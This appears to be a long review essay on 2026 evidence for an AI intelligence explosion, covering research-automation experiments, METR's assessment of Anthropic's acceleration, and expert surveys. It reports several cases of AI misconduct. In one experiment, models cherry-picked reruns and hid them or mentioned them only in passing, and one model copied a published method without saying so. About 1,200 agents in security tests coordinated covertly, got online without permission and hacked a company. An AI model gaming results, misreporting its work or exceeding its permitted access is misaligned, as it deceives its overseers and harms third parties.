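People can also use AI as an assistant rather than hand it the whole job. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program for training a model. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on how much a better model speeds up research, and this is the right kind of experiment to supply it. But it covers only one task, with an obvious measure of success, and has no comparison group working without AI.

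### Research without one

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a harder test by Epoch AI, in which agents had to invent a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one. The human comparison was a method from a recent paper, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen this paper, and Epoch cut off their internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time.

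On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, random variation alone will put the best of ten about 1.5 points above their mean, on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out. If people have to check every result this carefully, automated research saves them much less time.

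Two newer models probably had the human paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the published method, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original, so a lack of ideas was not the agents' only difficulty.

However, the agents were compared with a human method that succeeded well enough to be published. Epoch did not give other human teams the same problem and 3,000 hours, and many of them might also have failed. The result shows that the agents fell short of a good piece of human research, but not how they compare with a typical human attempt, and it covers only one problem.

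In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers, and asked people who had written each paper to grade the agent's answer as a conference submission. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt. The other was how a model that works with tables can detect that new data differ from the data it learned from. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on running AI models, and chips for experiments.

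The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing almost every technical fault themselves. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in endless errors. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

But both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours on weak evidence, and then argued that no solution of this kind could work. It never changed course, although 110 hours remained. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both stopped with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

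These agents did not inflate their results, and unlike the agents in Epoch's experiment, they dropped their more impressive claims when the evidence went against them. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the answers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when tested on one of the questions. The team could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic deliberately limits the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

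AI-written papers have passed peer review, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The best-known system, the AI Scientist, came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote up the results, according to an account published in *Nature* in March 2026. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, and one scored high enough for acceptance. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe four attempts to produce a paper with their own system. Three failed, and the fourth produced a paper that passed review at an experimental venue for AI authors.

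Peer review is also partly random. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a leading conference had two committees judge the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. If each of a system's papers has a one in five chance of acceptance, at least one of three submissions will be accepted about half the time. So the AI Scientist's result shows that AI can take a project from idea to finished paper, but not that it can do so reliably.

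Researchers have also tested judgement separately. In one part of METR's November update, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, they designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The second result bears more directly on an intelligence explosion, because designing tests is an ordinary part of AI research.

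Epoch tested models on its own office work, which includes planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met about two-thirds of the requirements on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested in November met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The pattern has exceptions. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can solve, although debugging usually has a clear measure of success. They also cite work in which AI sometimes outperformed experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Researchers can check such predictions by experiment, but they can't check a score for a philosophical argument that way.

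### Whether an explosion needs good judgement

AI might greatly speed up its own development even if it can't choose good research questions, because people could choose them and leave the rest to AI. Much of the work at AI companies may also consist of improving results on known measures, although Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies knows how much. Such a speedup would fit the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which AI rapidly gets better at work it can check.

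AI could also make up for poor judgement by testing more ideas. If one in ten of a person's ideas works and only one in a hundred of an AI's, the AI can find as many good ones by running ten times as many tests. That is easy when a test takes minutes on a small model. In a software-driven explosion, however, the stock of chips stays roughly constant, and some ideas show their value only in large experiments that use a lot of compute. Good judgement matters most for these experiments because it saves compute.

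The disadvantage grows with the length of a project. Suppose a project depends on a series of choices between two options, every choice must be right, and people choose correctly 77% of the time and AI 60%. People would get five choices in a row right 27% of the time and the AI 8%, so people would succeed about three and a half times as often. Over ten choices, they would succeed about twelve times as often. An AI that noticed its mistakes and went back would lose much less, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment rarely did so.

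People can make the important choices for now, but they would limit the pace of research if AI did everything else thousands of times faster. A sustained intelligence explosion would need AI to acquire the judgement to make these choices, or measurable goals that can replace that judgement. AI might acquire it through training, but this requires a way to score research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could provide the score, since they consistently rejected the agents' bad papers. A model could then learn to do research the way it learned mathematics, by making many attempts and keeping what scores well. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers recognize good research or reject everything.

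## What has been observed inside AI companies

Experiments show what AI can do on problems that researchers have chosen and prepared. AI companies can observe whether their own research speeds up as AI does more of it, which bears more directly on whether an intelligence explosion is likely. Most of the figures they publish give the share of work done by AI, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to how much faster the research is going.

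### How much of the work AI does

Chan and colleagues collect the main figures. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed on its own, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% to 26%. The second measure is stricter because it excludes work that people guided step by step, while the first includes code that AI wrote under close human direction.

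Anthropic grades work by how automated it is. Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the experiment with two unpublished papers, points out that Level 5 still accounted for 0% of the work. As far as he can tell, Level 5 means that an AI does a task fully autonomously, which is much less than building its own successor.

Early in 2026, OpenAI told METR that practically every part of the company used AI assistance. Google said the same of almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". These statements describe how widely staff use AI, not how much it achieves. OpenAI went further in September. Chan and colleagues summarize its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* as reporting that AI systems routinely complete research tasks that would take staff days. "Routinely" doesn't specify how often the systems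 fail at such tasks.

### Why a share is not a speed-up

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI does 80 hours of the work instantly. That leaves 20 hours, so the project goes five times faster. If people also need 10 hours to check the AI's work, it goes only 3.3 times faster.

The share of code that AI writes is an even less direct measure of how much AI speeds up research, because researchers do much besides coding. If a project takes 100 hours, half of them spent writing code, and AI instantly writes 80% of the code, 60 hours remain, and the project goes about 1.7 times faster. AI's share can also rise without saving anyone any time. If people still write 100 lines a day and AI adds 400, AI's share is 80%.

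The total amount of code is a better clue. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, concludes that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and all research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double their output and the amount of code they produced. An eightfold rise is inconsistent with those assumptions, so the extra code must be replacing some of the other work.

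This assumes that the new code is as valuable as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. A reader of Kwa's analysis suggests that teams now test many more ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before. Much of the extra code would then be for experiments that take little effort and lead nowhere. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from early 2026, gave a lower figure for the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times a few months later.

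Narayanan expects that having AI do a high share of the work will change less than people think. Many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers. They release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. He expects people in AI research to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but essential. That is a reasonable default assumption, but AI companies can test it directly by checking whether their models are improving faster.

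### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence from inside an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

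The data included test scores for models Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try those models itself. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR kept control of its methods and conclusions.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues used.

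| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The range in the second row is wide because the index has no natural unit. A model's score depends on how much harder one task is than another, which METR has to assume. The further apart the hardest tasks are in difficulty, the larger the latest models' gains. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

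METR suggests two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

"Twice as fast" on this scale also means much more than twice the gain in training efficiency. On Epoch AI's own index, the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point corresponds to about 15% more training efficiency. Because these percentages compound, 14 points correspond to a sevenfold gain in efficiency, and 28 points to about a fiftyfold gain.

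### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but its best guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace of progress doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times its original level without AI. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

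AI's share of the acceleration is much less certain than the acceleration itself. Anthropic's staff disagreed about it, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said AI could speed up the work by letting people try far more experiments, some of which they used to skip because each idea took a day or two to program. Bot Mutiny reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

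In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR reasonably treated this as very loose evidence. In its early 2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools, but believed they were working faster. AI has improved a lot since then, but people may still misjudge how much time it saves them. METR also criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

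In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the staff's figure may nevertheless be about right. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and better software. If each supplied half of the old progress and compute growth stays the same, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
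2. Better software takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra guesses about ten times as much by now.

The second step assumes that labour can partly make up for a lack of experimental compute. If it can't, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implies, even unlimited labour wouldn't double the pace. METR's finding is therefore evidence against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck, but only weak evidence. Anthropic's compute kept growing, and the share of its chips used for experiments may have risen even if its training compute didn't grow faster.

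### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to METR, Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

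The redactions matter most for claims about the future. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is more relevant to an intelligence explosion than the doubling is, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, and METR calls this reliance less than ideal.

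METR has interests too, because it needs companies to keep giving it access. It acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect that access. One member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

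### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, it is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic called it "plausible" that the speedup was above 2x. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97x. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to be meaningful as a measurement, but it could determine whether a company says it has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic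 risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In the first week of November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had done so. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. An expectation is enough under the policy, but the statement is largely a forecast, so it shouldn't count as a second observation confirming METR's.

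A company selling shares benefits if investors believe that its progress is speeding up. It also has reasons to understate any acceleration, because passing a safety threshold can alarm governments and customers. These incentives could bias its figures in either direction, which is a reason to want outside measurements. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep details secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show competitors how to go faster.

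### Naam's sceptical case

Five weeks before METR's report, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI's feedback on its own development is too weak for an explosion. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that progress takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to keep up the present pace. He also saw no signs of acceleration. His central estimate is that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

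In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the loop reaches the threshold if each extra point on the capability index makes research about 15% more productive. If the loop is five to ten times too weak, each point adds only 1.5% to 3%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above a model from February 2025, so research would have become 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over that period. That is close to the outside estimate of engineering speed-ups in early 2026, but it is hard to reconcile with AI causing most of a doubling in the pace of progress by October.

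METR's evidence suggests a smaller shortfall. By a rough calculation from Cotra's assumptions, ten times as much labour is worth about 3.2 times as much research, because labour is only half of the input. That averages about 7.5% a point over 16 points, or half of what the threshold requires. The true average is probably lower, because Anthropic's later models score higher than Opus 4.8. Naam may therefore be right that the loop can't yet sustain itself but overstate the shortfall.

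His claim that progress wasn't accelerating has held up less well. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, by testing which curves best predicted data they had not been fitted to. Epoch attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. That was a new method, so this acceleration isn't evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. In November, Epoch reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on its index, five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. At the usual 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take more than four months, but this one took about two. Epoch said the gain beat the earlier trend, though one record can't establish a new trend.

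Naam returned to the subject after METR's report in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which uses data from OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. For the same models, estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These comparisons imply that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. If AI's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, it can still routinely finish some tasks that take people days. But it isn't reliable enough for people to hand over most work without checking it.

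In an addendum, Naam considers the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth are, even a perfect researcher would never reach 80%, and the measure would understate AI's ability. Another objection is that the data come from OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic may be ahead of both. Naam replies that Anthropic should publish comparable data, and calls its redactions irresponsible.

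Naam's November evidence is compatible with METR's. METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks but was uncertain how far it carries over to other work, and Naam shows that AI is much less reliable on messy real work. Together, the results fit the kind of narrow acceleration Cunningham and colleagues describe.

### A one-time gain or a loop

A new tool can speed up research once without causing further speedups. The table uses made-up figures to compare three ways progress might continue after its pace doubles. Each figure is the number of points a company's best model gains on a capability index in half a year.

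| After the first half-year | Before | 1st half-year | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress returns to the old pace | 7 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Progress stays at the doubled pace | 7 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| The pace keeps rising by 40% | 7 | 14 | 20 | 27 | 38 |

After the first half-year, nobody could tell these possibilities apart. METR had about a year of data, which gave some evidence against the first row. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with the model Mythos, followed by a return to the old pace. The unreleased models make a lasting change more likely. But the data can't yet show whether the pace has only doubled or is still rising, and Cotra's warning that superintelligence could arrive within a year depends on the acceleration compounding.

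A rising pace wouldn't prove a self-sustaining loop either, because a company can also buy faster progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, which pays for more staff and chips. Acceleration bought this way isn't self-sustaining in Cunningham and colleagues' sense. Conversely, a steady pace wouldn't rule out a strengthening loop, because if ideas are getting harder to find, AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain that pace.

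To tell these cases apart, companies would have to record both their inputs and their results over several generations of models. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring reports on how much research AI contributes, how quickly algorithms improve, and how companies divide spending between people, experiments and running AI. The records should date each model from when staff first used it, since a model can speed up research for months before its release, or without ever being released. The tests also need to get harder. The best models increasingly score close to the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks, which could make a real acceleration look like a slowdown.

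## What experts expect, and what their disagreement shows

AI companies hold most of the measurements that would show whether AI research is accelerating, so governments and the public often rely on expert opinion. Researchers often survey AI experts about when human-level AI will arrive, but less often about how quickly superintelligence would follow.

### The polls behind the two books

Tegmark reports polls of AI researchers at two conferences. Half of those polled at the first expected human-level AI by 2055, and half at the later one expected it by 2047. Their answers indicate when a takeoff would start, but not how long it would last.

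Bostrom drew on a survey of 170 people conducted in 2012 and 2013, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person would exist by 2040. Respondents then had to assume that such AI would exist at some point, and estimate the chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of that point, and within 30 years.

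| Group | Answers | Response rate | Within 2 years (median) | Within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

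The overall figure of 75% is high largely because 42% of the answers came from conferences on general intelligence, which attract people who want to build it. The average of the four group medians is only about 64%, and the most cited authors gave a 50% chance.

These answers don't clearly support Bostrom's view that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one. The median probability of a takeoff within two years, which would include fast takeoffs and the quicker moderate ones, was only 10%. Most of the probability falls between two and thirty years, a range that also includes some slow takeoffs. The survey doesn't show how that probability is divided between takeoffs lasting a few years and those lasting decades.

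People who reject the whole idea may also have declined to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. They found no sign that nonrespondents expected later dates, but three answers are weak evidence.

### Larger surveys of AI researchers

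Katja Grace, whose *Superintelligence 6* criticized Bostrom's takeoff argument, has led three larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) covers the first, from 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers those of 2022 and 2023. All three define human-level AI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

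The table gives the median answers. The respondent counts come from the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. All the answers except the date in the first row assume that human-level AI has arrived.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which human-level AI has a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| AI vastly better than people within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
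| AI vastly better than people within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Argument for an explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| People answering each question about an explosion | 213–232 | 339–386 | 281–299 |
| Response rate for the whole survey | 21% | 17% | 15% |

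Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became famous, the date by which surveyed researchers expected human-level AI moved 13 years closer, but their answers about what would happen next stayed the same. They may have changed their minds about when a takeoff will begin without changing their minds about its speed. Another possible explanation for the unchanged answers is that many respondents gave a round number without much thought. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive.

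The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, but only about 300 answered each question about an intelligence explosion. That is still enough to estimate a median. A bigger limitation is that the answers are three years old and predate almost all the evidence from experiments and companies.

The survey's wording also affects what its answers mean. The survey described the argument for an explosion roughly as follows: if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback *could* make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. It then asked how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". Someone can agree that this could happen but think it probably won't, so an answer of about 50% isn't a 50% forecast of an explosion. And the question was about technology in general, while Chan and colleagues define an explosion by the progress of AI itself.

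The two-year questions have a different problem. The two years start only when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical work such as wiring a house. If AI takes over AI research before most other jobs, as Chan and colleagues think it may, an intelligence explosion could be over before the two years begin.

The 2016 respondents expected the opposite order. They gave human-level AI an even chance within 45 years, but their median estimates for the automation of AI research ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied. Ten years later, Anthropic said that AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision. This partial automation makes estimates of around a century look much too long.

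Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers a lot. In 2023, respondents gave machines an even chance of beating people at every *task* by 2047, but didn't give them an even chance of being able to take over every *occupation* until 2116. Grace and colleagues can't explain the 69-year gap. Since two such similar questions produced such different dates, nobody should treat a median of 10% as precise.

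A newer survey also had a wording problem. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23%. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that the institute presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. Experts who were certain of a middling outcome would also have answered 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to call that outcome rapid. The institute then corrected its report, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

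### Interviews with people in the field

Surveys show how far experts disagree but not why. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) looked for the reasons in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. The remaining five worked at other technology companies or non-profits.

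The interviewers had invited 182 people. Seven of those who agreed had written about self-improving AI or related topics, eight had taken part in relevant conference workshops, and ten came through professional contacts or recommendations from other participants. The interviewers tried to include people who disagreed with one another but did not intend the sample to be representative, so the interviews are evidence of which arguments people in the field use, but not of how many researchers accept them.

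Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet 16 doubted explosive growth because of technical limits, so at least 11 did both. They may have worried about explosive growth while doubting it would happen, or feared automated research for other reasons, such as the power it might give to one company. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

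The main split was between companies and universities. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path from today's coding tools to AI that does AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Interviewees named compute as a possible constraint on progress in 11 interviews, and data in five. People in both groups expected AI to be worse at coming up with good research ideas than at carrying them out. Some thought that producing ideas would be easy but telling the good ones from the bad would be hard. The experiments of 2026 have largely supported this view.

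Participants suggested several explanations for the split:

- **Experience.** Company researchers had watched AI overcome one supposed obstacle after another, and gave less weight to new objections.
- **Reputation.** Academics said that their colleagues reward criticism. One said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".
- **Recruitment.** People who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies.
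- **Money.** Companies have to impress investors, so they have reasons to exaggerate. One company researcher thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding.

Only the first reason is evidence about AI. People who have seen AI progress past earlier obstacles have good reason to doubt confident claims that the next one will stop it. But that experience doesn't show how quickly progress would continue after AI passes human level, because nobody has seen that happen.

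Field and colleagues also used their own definition of an explosion in their interviews, in which AI develops better AI ever faster, with exponential growth that eventually needs no human help. Someone could expect that to happen over 20 years and still reject Chan and colleagues' version, in which years of progress fit into months. Field and colleagues had Claude sort participants into categories for their charts, and one author developed the other categories alone, so the exact counts are less reliable than the reasons people gave.

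### Public positions in 2026

When Chan and colleagues published their call for preparation on 28 September 2026, most of the attention went to who had signed it. Besides Hinton and Bengio, the authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity, so they weren't speaking for their employers.

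The claim they signed is more modest than some coverage suggests. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) writes that the signatories say AI able to automate its own improvement "will create" an explosion, but later adds that they consider one far from certain. The paper says such AI "could" create one, calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and gives no probability. The signatures therefore show that 22 knowledgeable people think an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one, but not that any of them thinks it is more likely than not.

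In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take automated AI research seriously. But they don't assume it will lead to superintelligence, and they argue that people and organizations will determine how fast AI changes the world. A hospital, for example, can't change its procedures every time a better model comes out. Kapoor and his coauthors want to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

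This disagreement is mostly about what rapid AI progress would lead to, not whether it will happen. AI could make ten years' worth of progress in one year while most workplaces barely change. Chan and colleagues accept part of this view, saying that even superhuman AI may not speed up technology much because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

Slow adoption is less of a safeguard when AI can do harm without anyone adopting it. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to take security tests separately, coordinated through a makeshift message board. They got onto the internet without permission and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Kapoor and his co-authors have a stronger case on jobs and economic growth, where someone has to put AI to use, than on cyberattacks and loss of control.

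In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas expect intelligence to grow through large numbers of AI agents and people working together, rather than in a single all-powerful machine. Chollet also thought of intelligence as spread across a society, but he used the idea to argue against an explosion. A society of agents could advance slowly or very fast, so this view doesn't settle how quickly intelligence would grow.

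### Does disagreement mean that nobody knows?

Tegmark argues that because respected experts disagree, we don't know what will happen. This is a good argument against certainty, but it doesn't follow that every outcome is equally likely, or that an explosion has a 50% chance.

Ignorance alone can't produce a probability, because the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, even when nothing about AI changes. If the options are an explosion and no explosion, and each is equally likely, an explosion has a 50% chance. If they are Tegmark's fast takeoff, slow takeoff and no takeoff, a fast takeoff has a 33% chance. If they are Bostrom's three speeds and no takeoff, a fast takeoff has a 25% chance.

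The surveys also show that experts can disagree widely without their estimates being spread around 50%. In 2016, the middle half of respondents gave estimates from 1% to 25% for the chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI within two years. That is a 25-fold range, but all of it is well below 50%. Someone who chose 50% because nobody knows would be giving a higher figure than at least three-quarters of the experts.

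If we don't know which experts to trust, the natural choice is to weight them equally and take the mean. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the mean probability of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI was 19%, nearly twice the median, because a minority gave high figures. The mean for 30 years was 62%, lower than the median. Disagreement therefore moves both estimates closer to 50%, but the mean still implies that superintelligence within two years is unlikely.

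An average is only as good as the people and information behind it. Experts who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* people have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, chosen here for illustration, 25 experts are worth about 4.3 independent ones, and 300 experts only about 4.9. After the first few dozen, asking more people adds almost nothing. It would help more to find people who rely on different evidence.

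The recent research on intelligence explosions comes from a small, closely connected group. Chan's co-authors include Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who wrote some of the earlier papers on growth models. Chan and colleagues take their main estimate of the returns to research from Ho and Whitfill. Whitfill also co-wrote the study of compute bottlenecks with Wu, and both contributed to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Ho, Wu and Cunningham all commented on Chan and colleagues' paper. These papers therefore don't independently confirm one another, though the connections don't make any of the work wrong, and the authors often reach different conclusions.

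Who answers a survey matters as much as how many people do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example. Before an event at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe at around 50%. In 2023, the median AI researcher answered 5% to a similar question. The wording and the date differed, but much of the gap probably reflects who chooses to attend such an event.

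The large surveys could have the same problem, because their response rates were low. AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys, reported that 54% of respondents in 2022 thought the argument for an explosion had at least about even odds of being correct. But 83% of the people contacted didn't take part. The share among everyone contacted would be 9% if none of those people agreed and 92% if all of them did, though neither extreme is plausible. Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the topic in advance, and they found no sign of a strong bias. However, people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. If company researchers are more likely to expect an explosion, as the interviews suggest, the surveys may slightly understate how many AI researchers expect one.

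Company researchers have a commercial interest in the subject, but they also see unreleased models and internal results. If we discount their opinions, we lose some of that information. It is better to ask companies for data that outsiders can check, because its value depends less on the supplier's motives. The information gap between companies and outsiders may widen, since half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep their best AI research systems for internal use.

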